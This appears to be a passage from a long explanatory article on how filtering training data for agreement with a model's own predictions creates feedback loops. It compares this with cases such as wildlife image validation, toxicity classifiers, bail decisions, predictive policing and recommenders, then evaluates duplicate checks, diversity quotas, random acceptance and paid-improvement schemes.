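This filters on the model's confidence, which is slightly different from filtering on agreement. Someone who knows the species could still submit a photo that the model confidently gets wrong, with a correction, but someone who doesn't know it has no reason to question a score of 100%. Volunteers can also enter difficult observations through a website, so those aren't necessarily lost. The filter becomes part of a training loop only if later versions of the model are trained on the accepted records.

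Observations in the NDFF, the Dutch national database of plants and animals, were growing faster than the number of experts, which created pressure to automate validation. According to a draft report (NDFF, 2022), 350 experts checked more than 3 million observations by hand in 2021. Image recognition did more than half of the bee validations that year, after the team switched it on for a set of species that seemed suitable.

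Automatic approval also made a consistent error, approving lobsters with a reddish tint as red swamp crayfish, so the team raised the required confidence to 99%. A stricter threshold helps with such errors only if the model is less confident about lobsters than about crayfish. The experts who check mosses reported a growing number of wrong names entered through ObsIdentify by people who made little effort to find the right one. They proposed that when the app's confidence is below 80%, it should suggest no species and record the plant as "moss unknown".

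An Australian platform sets more conditions. According to NatureMapr's *Biodiversity information handling and data quality*, its model may confirm a record only if all of the following are true:

- The model gives a probability of at least 99%.
- A person has already identified the record at least to a broad category.
- The model has trained on at least 100 images of the species.
- The model has trained on at least half of the species in that category.

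Human moderators can overrule the model, and NatureMapr uses those corrections as further training. An agreement filter would exclude exactly these examples.

*Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar division of labour for motion-triggered cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. A model labels every image. Its confident predictions become pseudo-labels for the next round of training, and experts label the rest. In a test on a later batch of known images, people labelled only 21.3%, and the retrained model averaged 77.2% accuracy across species. A conventional model trained on human labels for every image reached 75.8%. Without any new human labels, the mixed method's accuracy fell to 69.2%. The mixed and conventional methods also differed in how they handled rare species, so the pseudo-labels may not explain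 the mixed method's small advantage.

They then ran the model on 623,333 new images. It made confident predictions for 78.7% of them, and two experts who checked 1,000 of those predictions found 88.6% correct. If that sample is representative, about 56,000 wrong labels could have entered the next round of training.

Some of those errors concern animals the model had never seen. The new images included 24 of reintroduced African wild dogs and five of leopards, which had returned on their own. The model flagged 20 of the wild dog images and four of the leopard images for human review, but confidently assigned the other five to species it already knew. The next model would therefore train on four wild dog images labeled as other species, alongside 20 labeled correctly by people. Miao and colleagues recommend that experts keep checking random samples of the confident predictions, since errors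 there could otherwise accumulate. They had not yet retrained the model on the new images, so the study shows which errors would enter the loop but not their effect over many rounds.

### Perspective, a filter that also gave the grades

Perspective is a free classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores how "toxic" a comment is. It began in 2017 and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw will shut it down on December 31, 2026. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data in 29 of these papers and to evaluate language models in 61. Researchers also trained other toxicity classifiers on Perspective's scores, then evaluated those classifiers by how well they matched Perspective's scores.

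Hartmann and colleagues argue that using one tool for all these jobs hides its errors. Perspective too often flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs and text about gay and transgender people. In an early evaluation by Jigsaw itself, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

If the toxicity classifier Perspective wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts in one dialect and 2% of other harmless posts, a developer who deletes everything it flags loses a fifth of the harmless posts in that dialect. A model trained on the remaining data will probably write less in that dialect, so Perspective will flag less of its output. The model will then look safer on Perspective's scores than one that writes the dialect well.

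The grades also depended on which version of Perspective produced them. Jigsaw retrained it without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark.

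Researchers' use of Perspective both to filter and to grade is well documented, but the claim that this amplified its errors is mostly an inference. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the claim is based on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers. They also point out that Jigsaw published far more about its tool than its competitors did about theirs, so Perspective's long list of faults doesn't prove that it was worse.

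*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) gives some experimental support for parts of the argument. Welbl and colleagues tested filtering and other ways of making language models less toxic. These methods improved the models' automatic toxicity scores but made the models worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained. The study covered one round of training and grading, so it doesn't show errors growing from one generation of models to the next.

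Perspective filtered text for other models to learn from, whereas in an agreement filter the model being trained selects its own data. Perspective therefore acted as a separate verifier, like the one in Yi and colleagues' theory, and models trained on the text it selected would tend to move towards its standard of toxicity. The classifiers that learned from Perspective's scores are closer to an agreement filter, because their developers rewarded them for matching those scores, whether or not the scores were right.

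### Loans and bail

A lender that retrains its model on past loans learns from its defaults but never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid. If the model bases its decisions only on the application, it selects on the input x alone, whereas an agreement filter selects on x and the label y together. The repayment rate among approved applicants of a certain kind is then the true rate for that kind, which is another advantage of the lender's data over an agreement filter's. Neither dataset contains information about the kinds of cases that are always excluded, such as applicants the lender's model always rejects.

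People who make such decisions often know more than the records show. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied this in *The Selective Labels Problem*, with bail as their main example. Judges decide which defendants to release before trial, and courts can observe failures to return only among those released. A judge may notice something that isn't in the file, such as a supportive family in the courtroom. Released defendants may therefore be safer than detained defendants with identical files, and a model trained only on released defendants would then underestimate the risk of detained ones.

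This also makes it hard to tell whether a model would do better than a judge. Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, takes advantage of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others:

1. Find a lenient judge and a strict one who receive similar cases. Suppose that, out of 100 defendants each, the lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge releases 80.
2. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court knows what happened to all of them.
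3. Let the model choose the 10 riskiest of the 90 to detain, which leaves 80, the same number that the strict judge released.
4. Compare the failures. If 14 of the strict judge's 80 failed to return, but only 10 of the model's 80 did, the model made better choices.

The method doesn't require guessing what a detained defendant would have done, but it can't test the model on the 10 people whom even the lenient judge detained.

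The outcomes are missing here because of how courts and lenders keep records. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their method on real data from criminal justice and other fields, but they compared models with people and did not follow a model through repeated retraining. The feedback loop for bail is therefore an inference about what would happen if courts retrained a model on the outcomes of its own recommendations.

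A decision based on a prediction can also make that prediction come true. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a bank considers an applicant risky and charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost causes the default. Similarly, doctors who expect a patient to die may withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies. Such data would pass any check for wrong labels, since the borrower did default and the patient did die. An agreement filter distorts the sample but doesn't change the outcomes themselves, so an outside check could in principle find what is missing. If the prediction caused the outcome, a check would also have to establish what would have happened without the prediction.

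A model's predictions can also lead to actions that make them look wrong. If a hospital gives extra care to patients whom a model predicts will return, and the care works, the data will show that high-risk patients rarely come back. A model trained on that data might then wrongly classify such patients as not needing the care.

### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime data to direct patrols, and what the patrols find can become new data. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) showed mathematically how this feedback can run out of control. They modelled the software as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. The colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the police go. The ball always goes back into the urn, and if the police discover a crime, another ball of the same colour is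 added.

Suppose the urn starts with 10 balls each for neighbourhoods A and B, and police discover a crime on 60% of visits to A and 50% of visits to B. A should get about 55% of the patrols, in proportion to its crime. But A's balls multiply faster on average. By the time B has 1,000 balls, A has about 2,500 and gets 72% of the patrols, and in the long run it gets nearly all of them.

If the two crime rates are equal, the outcome depends on luck. With 10 balls each at the start, A's share of the patrols will usually settle between about 30% and 70%, depending on the first few discoveries. The police data would then seem to show a real difference between the neighbourhoods.

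Predictive policing resembles an agreement filter more closely than lending does. The software in effect predicts crime in A, and the urn changes only if the police find a crime there. A crime in B does not change the urn while the police are in A.

Crimes that residents report can enter the data regardless of where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that including these reports weakens the runaway effect but doesn't remove it. In their model, giving less weight to crimes that police discover in places they visit more often does remove it. This is a form of importance weighting, and it can work here because every neighbourhood keeps some chance of a visit.

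The evidence for this loop consists of proofs and simulations. The main field evidence against it comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) report no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests between patrols guided by an algorithm and those guided by human analysts. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded a company that sells such software, which calls for some caution, but random assignment makes the comparison fairly strong.

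The two studies tested different things. The trial compared an algorithm with analysts who may have had biased data of their own, and it did not test whether patrols become more concentrated as the algorithm retrains. It is good evidence that the software did not make arrests noticeably more unequal than the existing practice did, but much weaker evidence about whether either followed the true crime rate.

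### Recommender systems

A recommender system learns from what people watch or buy, but people choose mostly from what it shows them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. When the simulated systems retrained on behaviour they had influenced, users' choices became more alike without serving the users better.

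There is also a theoretical reply to the worry that such loops must run out of control. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that repeated retraining can recover information about the world even when the model strongly influences its own data. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. The average watch time is then

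s + βf,

where f is the current prediction, β is the strength of the model's influence, and s is the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality. If the platform retrains with a penalty δ on large predictions, the next prediction is

(s + βf) / (1 + δ).

Suppose s is 2 minutes, β is 0.5 and there is no penalty. If the model starts by predicting 10 minutes, its next predictions are 7, 5.5 and 4.75. If it starts at zero, they are 2, 3 and 3.5. Both sequences approach 4 minutes, so the effect of the initial error fades. With β at 1.5, the predictions would grow without limit, but a penalty of 2 would make them settle at 1.33 minutes.

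The starting prediction doesn't affect where the loop settles, but the model's influence does. Half of the 4 minutes comes from the promotion. If the influence is equally strong for every video, it changes all the predictions by the same factor and doesn't affect the ranking. Hardt also works out the case where the influence varies between videos. A second video with an s of only 1.5 but a β of 0.7 would settle at 5 minutes and rank above the first, better video.

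The proof also assumes that every kind of input keeps appearing in the data, however rarely. A video that the platform never shows produces no watch time, so nothing can correct a prediction that is too low. When the platform does show a video, data from people who ignore it can correct a prediction that is too high. Recommenders are therefore more like lenders than like an agreement filter, because their data can reveal mistakes about what they promote but not about what they leave out.

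An agreement filter is the extreme case of Hardt's formula. If the data include only labels that match the current prediction, the average label for any accepted input is f. Then s is zero and β is 1, so without a penalty the next prediction is the same as the last. With a penalty, the predictions shrink towards zero. Hardt's result holds only if some part of the data, however small, doesn't depend on the model, and an agreement filter removes all of that part.

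## Do diversity requirements and duplicate checks solve the problem?

Diversity requirements and duplicate checks can slow the damage from an agreement filter, but they can't repair it, because they only select from examples that the model already classifies correctly. If h(x) = y for every example in a set, the same is true of every subset, so the current model makes no errors on the selected data, however varied they are.

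Harris and Waggoner suggested that the contract for their shared model could reject duplicate or similar data. In a version without payments, contributors could earn badges for submitting diverse examples or examples with different labels. Harris and Waggoner left the method for computing such badges to later experiments.

A developer can reject duplicates, require examples from across the range of inputs, set a quota for each label, or require data from varied contributors. The table applies these rules to two earlier examples. In the first, a counting model starts with 6 negative and 4 positive reviews containing "wicked", although 70% of all reviews containing the word are positive. In the second, a nearest centroid model has its boundary at 12 and misclassifies a small group between 12 and 13.

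| Rule added to the filter | "Wicked" reviews, negative to positive | Centroid boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 to 4 | 12 |
| One copy per input | 7 to 4 | 12 |
| At most 10 new examples per kind of input | 16 to 4 | 12 |
| 30 new examples per label | 36 to 34 | 12 |
| One example per contributor | 36 to 4 | 12 |

The right answers would be a positive majority among the "wicked" reviews and a boundary just above 13. The label quota comes closest to that majority, but only because it lets in 30 positive reviews that the filter would reject.

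### Rejecting duplicates

If the check treats all reviews containing "wicked" as the same input, only one of the 30 agreeing reviews enters the training data. The model's confidence in its wrong answer then rises from 60% to 64%, rather than to 90%. If the developer later dropped the filter, four positive reviews would be enough to correct the model, compared with 33 without the duplicate check.

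But a duplicate check can also block the correction. Without an agreement filter, 100 new reviews are enough to correct the model. If the developer keeps only one copy of each label, the counts are 7 to 5 and the model is still wrong. Removing duplicates discards useful information about how often each label occurs.

*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages, gives some evidence that the number of copies matters. Its developers kept one document from each group of near-duplicates and recorded the size of the group. They then repeated some documents up to 10 times, favouring the group sizes from which their quality filters had removed the least. This generally improved the models they trained. In French, documents that appeared only once or had very many copies were of lower quality than those in between.

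The duplicate check has to compare labels as well as inputs. If the contract rejected every repeated input, a vandal could submit an input with the wrong label first and keep the correct label out.

Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a short code, or hash, from each text, and identical texts have identical codes. For near-duplicates, a common measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in the two together. *TuneAhead* (2026) gives 0.9 as an example of a threshold. Here is how three reviews compare with "Two hours I will treasure forever, especially the power cut":

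| Review | Shared words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Two hours I will always treasure, especially the power cut" | 9 of 11 | 0.82 |
| "Two hours I will treasure forever" | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |
| "The blackout was the highlight of the evening" | 1 of 15 | 0.07 |

None of the reviews counts as a duplicate at a threshold of 0.9, not even the first, which is a trivial rewording of the original. The second is plain praise, yet it scores much higher than the third, which makes the same joke as the original.

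Comparing every pair of texts takes too long for a large collection, so developers often use MinHash, which gives each text a set of short fingerprints. The chance that two texts share a given fingerprint equals their Jaccard similarity, s. *FineWeb2* used 14 groups of eight fingerprints, based on sequences of five words. If two documents count as duplicates whenever a whole group matches, the chance of catching a pair is

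1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

This is about 92% for a similarity of 0.8 and 5% for 0.5.

To catch texts that differ in wording but not in meaning, developers use a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure the cosine similarity between embeddings. *CuraWeb* (2026) gives 0.95 as an example of the usual cut-off, but objects to discarding a document after a single match and instead adds up penalties from several matches. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), which looked for training texts that repeat test questions in other words, found a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 practical. The gap probably reflects different embeddings and purposes, so a developer can't simply copy a threshold from another project.

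A dataset that grows continuously also needs a duplicate check that compares new examples with those from earlier runs. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a set of tools for preparing training data, can detect duplicates using hashes, MinHash and embeddings, and it saves the embeddings so that later runs can't add the same examples again.

### Spreading examples over the inputs

The simplest spread rule divides the inputs into bins and requires the same number of examples from each. In the centroid example, with bins one unit wide, the eight bins between 8 and 16 stay empty. Seven are empty because no real examples exist there. The eighth, from 12 to 13, is empty because the filter rejects every correctly labelled example in it. All eight bins look the same in the accepted data, so the developer needs unlabelled inputs to see which one has real examples.

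A reward for filling gaps could make the model worse. The filter accepts an example at 12.5 only if it is labeled B, which is the wrong label. If contributors added examples until the bin containing 12.5 held as many as each of class B's other bins, the average of class B would fall from 20 to 19.2. The boundary would then move down from 12 to 11.6, when it should move up.

Spread rules also replace the real frequencies with artificial ones. The small group makes up a quarter of class A but occupies only one of the class's nine bins. Even without an agreement filter, filling the bins equally would put the boundary at 12.47 and misclassify about half of the small group. The same model classifies everything correctly when trained on the real proportions.

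Bins aren't practical for text or images, so developers score a selection by how similar its members are. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*, give this measure for a selection of S texts:

diversity = −(1/2S²) × sum of K(z_i, z_j) over all pairs.

Here z_i is the embedding of text i, and K is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The value of each text depends on which others are selected, so a greedy algorithm repeatedly adds whichever text improves the score most. This can be very slow. For a related measure, Fan and colleagues needed up to 78 hours to select from 100,000 texts, and they developed a method that took about 99% less time.

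Another way to encourage variety is to give each additional similar item less credit. Suppose a selection earns log(1 + n) points for each kind of review, where n is the number of that kind. The first sarcastic review adds 0.69 points, the second 0.41 and the tenth only 0.10. With room for 40 reviews, a greedy algorithm would choose 20 plain ones and 20 sarcastic ones from the film program's accepted data. But the 20 sarcastic reviews would all be ones that the program already classifies correctly.

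Experiments on language models suggest that diversity is a poor goal on its own but a useful addition to quality. Fan and colleagues selected texts from FineWeb, a large collection of English web pages, and trained two models on each selection. These are the average scores on 12 tasks:

| Training data | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All of FineWeb | 44.9 | 50.7 |
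| Texts too similar in meaning removed | 43.8 | 50.0 |
| Selected for quality by a classifier | 46.9 | 52.2 |
| Selected for quality and diversity | 48.1 | 52.6 |

Removing similar texts made both models slightly worse than training on all the texts. Fan and colleagues explain that good and bad texts both contain a lot of repetition, so filtering by similarity alone removes both equally.

Selecting only for quality can leave too little variety. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) found that the highest-scoring texts were relatively similar and that models did better when trained on texts from a broader range of scores. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), removing the diversity rules worsened the results, but the selected data still worked better than the full dataset. *H-MSAE* (2026) found that random selection kept relatively broad diversity but gave lower average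 quality.

These experiments don't involve an agreement filter. Their starting collections include plenty of text that the model predicts badly, so a diversity rule can choose some of it. An agreement filter would remove all of that text before the diversity rule was applied.

Spreading a selection across a model's own output has a similar limit. Qiao and colleagues tested this with image generators and measured recall, which is how much of the real variety the images cover. On CIFAR-10, choosing from every cluster of generated images gave a recall of 0.40, compared with 0.48 for random selection. The method did not lower recall on the other two datasets, and it raised recall considerably on faces.

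### Setting quotas by label

With an equal quota of 30 new reviews per label, the counting model's estimated probability that a "wicked" review is positive rises to 49%. That is almost enough to change its answer, but the true figure is 70%. Repeating the quota wouldn't change the answer, because there would always be two more negative reviews than positive ones, as there were at the start. A quota of 30 negative and 70 positive reviews would correct the model, but the developer would have to learn those proportions from a source other than the filtered data.

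Quotas seem to help when they are based on good information about the class proportions. *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to FixMatch when the pseudo-labels depart from the overall class distribution. With the penalty, the model found many more examples of the rarest class and about as many of the most common class as before.

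A softer version adjusts the confidence threshold for each class. *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026) lowers it for classes that the model has learned badly or predicts less often than expected from the labelled data. In a test on outlining regions in images, either adjustment alone brought recall on rare classes to about 77%, and both together brought it to 86%. Precision, the share of predictions that are right, also rose, from 78% to 84%. This method relies on labelled data with roughly the right class proportions. In the filtered "wicked" data, only 10% of the reviews are positive, so using that data as the guide would preserve the error.

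The effect of a quota also depends on whether it applies to the whole dataset or to each kind of input. The film program could meet a quota for equal numbers of positive and negative reviews across the whole dataset with plain praise and plain complaints, all of which it already classifies correctly. A contributor could earn a badge for "different labels" the same way. Only a quota for each kind of input, such as reviews containing "wicked", forces the dataset to include examples that the model gets wrong.

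Such a quota conflicts with the refund rule. Suppose 30 people each pay a deposit of 50 units and submit a positive "wicked" review, while another 30 submit negative ones. The counts reach 36 to 34, so the model still predicts negative. The people with positive reviews fail the refund test and could lose up to 1,500 units in total, although their labels are true. Those with negative reviews get their deposits back and can claim part of the lost ones.

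Anyone who foresees this won't submit a positive review, so the quota will stay unfilled. The developer could exempt these reviews from the refund rule, but would then need another way to check their labels.

### Requiring varied contributors

Different people know different things, so data from many contributors should cover more than data from a few. Filtering for agreement with the model removes much of this benefit. If 30 people each look up the model's answer and submit only a review that matches it, they all apply the same filter.

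Pl@ntNet encourages variety within each person's contributions. According to Lefort and colleagues, the weight of a user's vote is

w = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74,

where n is the number of different species the user has identified correctly. Species in the user's own observations count fully, and those identified only by voting on other people's observations count a tenth as much. Someone who correctly identifies the same daisy 1,000 times gets credit for one species. A user with eight species has a weight of 2.05, just enough to validate an observation alone, and a user with 100 has a weight of 8.2.

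On disputed observations, this rule recovered more of the species that experts had identified than a rule that weights users by how often they agree with the majority. Rewarding breadth therefore seems better than rewarding agreement. However, the experts have probably identified many species, so rewarding breadth may give extra weight to their votes, which the test treats as correct.

Pl@ntNet's rule still depends partly on agreement, because an identification counts as correct only if it matches the current consensus. A user who recognises a rare plant that everyone else mislabels gets no credit for it until the consensus changes.

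The best evidence for using varied contributors comes from Qiao and colleagues, who divided real images unevenly among 10 parties. They tried two ways of combining the parties' knowledge without sharing the images.

In the first, every party scores each generated image by how well it helps match that party's own data. A greedy algorithm then builds a selection U with the highest value of

sum over parties k of g(total of party k's scores for the images in U),

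where g can be log(1 + z). If one party's scores already total 9, another image worth 1 point to it adds only 0.10. The same image would add 0.69 for a party whose total is zero, so the algorithm favours parties that the selection has neglected. The second scheme computes a kind of average of the parties' data and selects images that match it. The developer can reuse this average when the generated images change.

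These are the FID scores after 10 rounds, where lower is better:

| Selection | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Every party scores the images | 71 | 65 | 69 |
| Average of the parties' data | 85 | 69 | 75 |

On CIFAR-10, recall also rose from 0.48 with random selection to 0.58 and 0.57. The gains are large and appear on all three datasets. But each party judged the images against real data the others didn't have, and their combined data was broad. Contributors who all check their submissions against the same model add no such information. Qiao and colleagues also warn that if most of the parties are biased or malicious, the method could impose their shared bias.

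### How contributors can get around the rules

Contributors can satisfy many diversity rules without adding anything new. Someone who wants refunds for easy examples can reword "A dull, lifeless mess" as "A lifeless, dull film". The two phrases share three of the five distinct words between them, so they pass a duplicate check based on Jaccard similarity. A language model could write thousands of such variations cheaply.

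The variations may teach a model very little. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared the gradients that different texts produce. In weaker models, a text and its translation often had no more in common than two unrelated texts. In stronger models, they pushed the weights in increasingly similar directions. For n texts that express K different meanings equally often, Kazdan and colleagues estimate the effective number of examples as

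n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K),

where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the model responds to meaning, as opposed to wording. If 1,000 reviews express only 50 different meanings, they are worth about 334 examples at a ρ of 0.1, but only 53 at 0.9. A duplicate check that compares words would therefore overstate the variety of the data most for the strongest models.

Contributors can also pretend to be several people. Under Pl@ntNet's formula, a user who has identified 16 species has a weight of 3.0. Two accounts with eight of those species each would have a combined weight of 4.1.

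Burnat and Davidson (2026) studied this problem in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* for payments based on the Shapley value, which is the average amount that a contributor's data add to the model's performance over all the orders in which the contributors could join. Suppose two people's data are useful only together, so each gets half of the payment. If one of them splits their data between two accounts, and the model needs all three parts, each account gets a third, so that person now gets two thirds for the same data. They prove that no payment rule can always give every account its exact Shapley value and also make such splitting unprofitable.

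They then simulated eight contributors with 60 examples each. As a defence, they grouped near-identical examples and calculated payments for the groups instead of the accounts. The table gives the cheater's payment as a multiple of what the cheater would have earned honestly.

| Method of cheating | Payment by account | Payment by group |
|---|---|---|
| Three accounts, no copies | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| Several accounts with exact copies | 1.74 | 0.96 |
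| Several accounts with near-copies | 1.74 | 0.96 |

Grouping removed the profit from copying but had no effect on splitting, because the accounts had no examples in common. Loosening the similarity threshold to 0.85 raised the payment for splitting to 1.84 times the honest payment, because it wrongly grouped examples from independent contributors and gave the extra accounts a larger share.

The right threshold also depended on the data. Thresholds of 0.90 and above worked for near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, but only thresholds up to 0.90 worked for news articles. Burnat and Davidson conclude that a developer can't stop people from splitting their data across accounts without evidence from outside the examples, such as identity checks or links between accounts. Requiring data from many contributors therefore offers little protection on a public blockchain, where one person can open as many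 accounts as they like.

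## Do outside checks, pay for improvement or a search for disagreement work better?

Accepting some examples at random, paying for improvement and searching for disagreement can each bring in corrections that an agreement filter leaves out, but none is best at everything. Random samples give the most reliable measure of how often a model is wrong, payment for improvement removes the reward for easy examples, and searching for disagreement finds rare mistakes fastest. All three depend on labels or test data that don't come from the model.

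### Accepting some disagreements at random

The simplest repair is to keep a random share, r, of the examples that fail the agreement filter. Each one kept is given a weight of 1/r in training, so that together they also represent the failing examples that were left out.

In the "wicked" example, the filter adds only the 30 negative reviews out of 100 new ones to the original 6 negative and 4 positive. If the developer also accepts a random 10% of the 70 positive reviews, about seven more get in:

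| Rule | Negative | Positive | Model's estimate of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement filter only | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| Plus 10% of disagreements | 36 | 11 | 23% |
| Plus 10% of disagreements, each counted ten times | 36 | 74 | 67% |
| No filter | 36 | 74 | 67% |

Without the weights, more data would not correct the model. Every additional 100 reviews would add 30 negative and about seven positive ones, so the wrong majority would keep growing. The developer would have to accept more than 43% of the disagreements to reverse that majority.

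The price of the weights is variance. Seven is only the average number of positive reviews that get in, and the standard deviation is about 2.5, which becomes 25 after weighting. There is a 7% chance that three or fewer get in, and the model would then still predict negative. If N examples disagree with the model, the variance of their weighted count is

N × (1 − r) / r.

When r is 1%, the standard deviation rises to 83, and there is a 49% chance that none of the 70 reviews is included. With more data, the standard deviation shrinks relative to the expected count. At r = 10%, it is 36% of the expected count for 70 disagreements and 3.6% for 7,000.

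The weights also restore the influence of false labels that the filter would have removed. A vandal's label has a 10% chance of being accepted and then counts ten times, so on average it has as much influence as it would with no filter. A developer who trusted every label could accept them all and avoid the extra variance. Random acceptance therefore makes most sense when a person checks the labels it lets in. If the film program disagrees with 125 of 1,000 submitted reviews, someone would have to check only 12 or 13.

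But random acceptance can't recover examples that people never submit. Suppose the refund rule exempted a random 10% of submissions from its test. In the earlier example, the expected loss on a sarcastic review would fall from 35 units to 31.5, which is still 14 times the loss on a plain one. The developer would do better to pay someone to label a random sample of the reviews people actually write.

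### Measuring what the accepted data hide

The same random sample can show how accurate the model is. The film program scores 100% on the data it has accepted. On 200 randomly chosen reviews labeled by people, it would get about 175 right, or 87.5%, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. About 20 of the 200 would be sarcastic, and it would get about four of those right. Twenty reviews are enough to reveal the problem but too few to measure it well, since the standard error for sarcastic reviews is about 9 points.

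Wang and colleagues, who want a low-compute predictor to screen problems before a language model attempts them, recommend a similar check. The language model would also attempt a small sample of the problems the predictor rejected, and the results would help retrain the predictor. To estimate what share of all problems is useful, they recommend a sample chosen without the predictor.

They also discuss giving priority to cases where the predictor is uncertain, which is a less complete check than random sampling. If the film program is 96% sure that the line about the power cut is positive, a search for uncertain predictions would probably miss it. A random sample is as likely to include a confident mistake as any other case.

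A test set loses some of its value once a developer uses it to choose between versions of a model. The version with the best score is usually both good and lucky, so its score overstates how good it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured it in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, tested them on a fixed set of tasks, and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. Hu and Tang then used 600 other tasks to measure the real change in performance.

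For a single round with fresh tasks, their theory gives the average overstatement as

κ × e² / √(s² + e²).

Here s is the spread in the real quality of the new versions, e is the spread of the measurement errors that differ between them, and κ depends on the number of versions (1.03 for four). If s is 3 points and e is 5.6 points with 16 test tasks, the winner's score overstates its gain by about 5.1 points. With 256 tasks, e falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement falls to 0.6 points.

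Actual loops reuse the same tasks for many rounds, so the error can build up. The final scores of the main loops were 13 to 20 points above the real accuracy with 16 tasks, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. The problem was worst where there was little left to improve. When Hu and Tang started a newer model with instructions that already worked well, scores in the 16-task loops rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two kinds of task, while the real changes were −2.2 and 0 points.

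Hu and Tang tested the first and latest instructions on 64 tasks that the loop had never used, which increased the number of evaluations by about a tenth. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But 5.7 points is still about as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred tasks.

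Fresh data helped less in choosing better instructions. One rule picked the best version on half of the tasks and kept it only if it also won on the other half. This rule's final instructions scored 1.6 points lower on average than the simple rule's, but the difference could be chance. Using 256 tasks instead of 16 raised one model's real gain on question sorting from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but made no clear difference on maths problems.

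These loops changed instructions, not training data, so they are only indirect evidence about self-validated datasets. The fresh tasks also came from the same collections as the tasks used for selection, so they could correct for luck but not for kinds of task missing from those collections.

### Paying for improvement

Besides the refund rule, Harris and Waggoner designed a scheme that pays contributors for making the model better. It draws on prediction markets, where people earn money by moving a shared forecast closer to the truth. An outside sponsor, such as a company or university, provides the money and the test set:

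1. The sponsor deposits a bounty, B, and chooses a loss, L, which measures how badly a model does on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The sponsor divides a secret test set into 100 parts and publishes a hash of each, which makes it impossible to change them later without anyone noticing. The contract picks 10 parts at random for the sponsor to reveal.
3. Contributors each deposit one unit and submit data. The model updates after every submission.
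4. At the end, the sponsor reveals the other 90 parts, and the contract uses them to work out the payments.

For each unit of the bounty, a contributor earns

L(previous model) − L(new model).

Suppose the bounty is 1,000 units and the loss is the film program's error rate, which starts at 0.125. Someone who submits plain reviews that don't change any predictions gets only the deposit back. Someone whose sarcastic reviews lower the error rate to 0.105 earns 0.02 of the bounty, or 20 units. Under the refund rule, the second person would have been more likely than the first to lose money.

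The choice of loss affects who gets paid. In the "wicked" example, the model's prediction changes only after three positive reviews. If the test set contains only reviews with that word and the loss is the error rate, the first two reviews earn nothing and the third earns 0.4 per unit. The logarithmic penalty used in training would spread the reward more fairly, with 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03 for the three reviews. It would also punish someone who submitted the 30 agreeing negative reviews, because these would make the model more confident in its wrong answer and raise the average penalty from 0.79 to 1.64, which the contract would cap at 1. With the error rate as the loss, the same person would merely earn nothing.

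The scheme can make an honest contributor lose money. The contract repeats the calculation once for every unit of the bounty, and anyone whose balance falls below one unit drops out. This keeps the required deposit small, but it also limits what a vandal can lose. Suppose a vandal raises the error rate from 0.125 to 0.135, and an honest contributor then lowers it to 0.130. In the first round, the vandal loses 0.01 units and drops out, while the honest contributor gains 0.005. After that, the contract compares the honest contributor's model with the one before the vandal's, which had an error rate of 0.125. The honest contributor loses 0.005 in each of the next two rounds and drops out with 0.995 units, despite having repaired half the damage.

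The sponsor also has to give up the whole bounty. If the contributors together reduce the error rate from 0.125 to 0.05, they receive 75 of the 1,000 units and the other 925 stay locked in the contract. Harris and Waggoner chose this because a sponsor who could recover the rest might profit by choosing a misleading test set that kept payments low.

How well paying for improvement works depends on how closely the test set represents real use. If the test set contains no sarcasm, contributors earn nothing for corrections about sarcasm. If it comes from data the model has already accepted, the error rate starts at zero, so nobody can earn anything. A biased test set would steer contributions towards its own bias, much as a biased verifier does with generated data.

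### Letting contributors test one another

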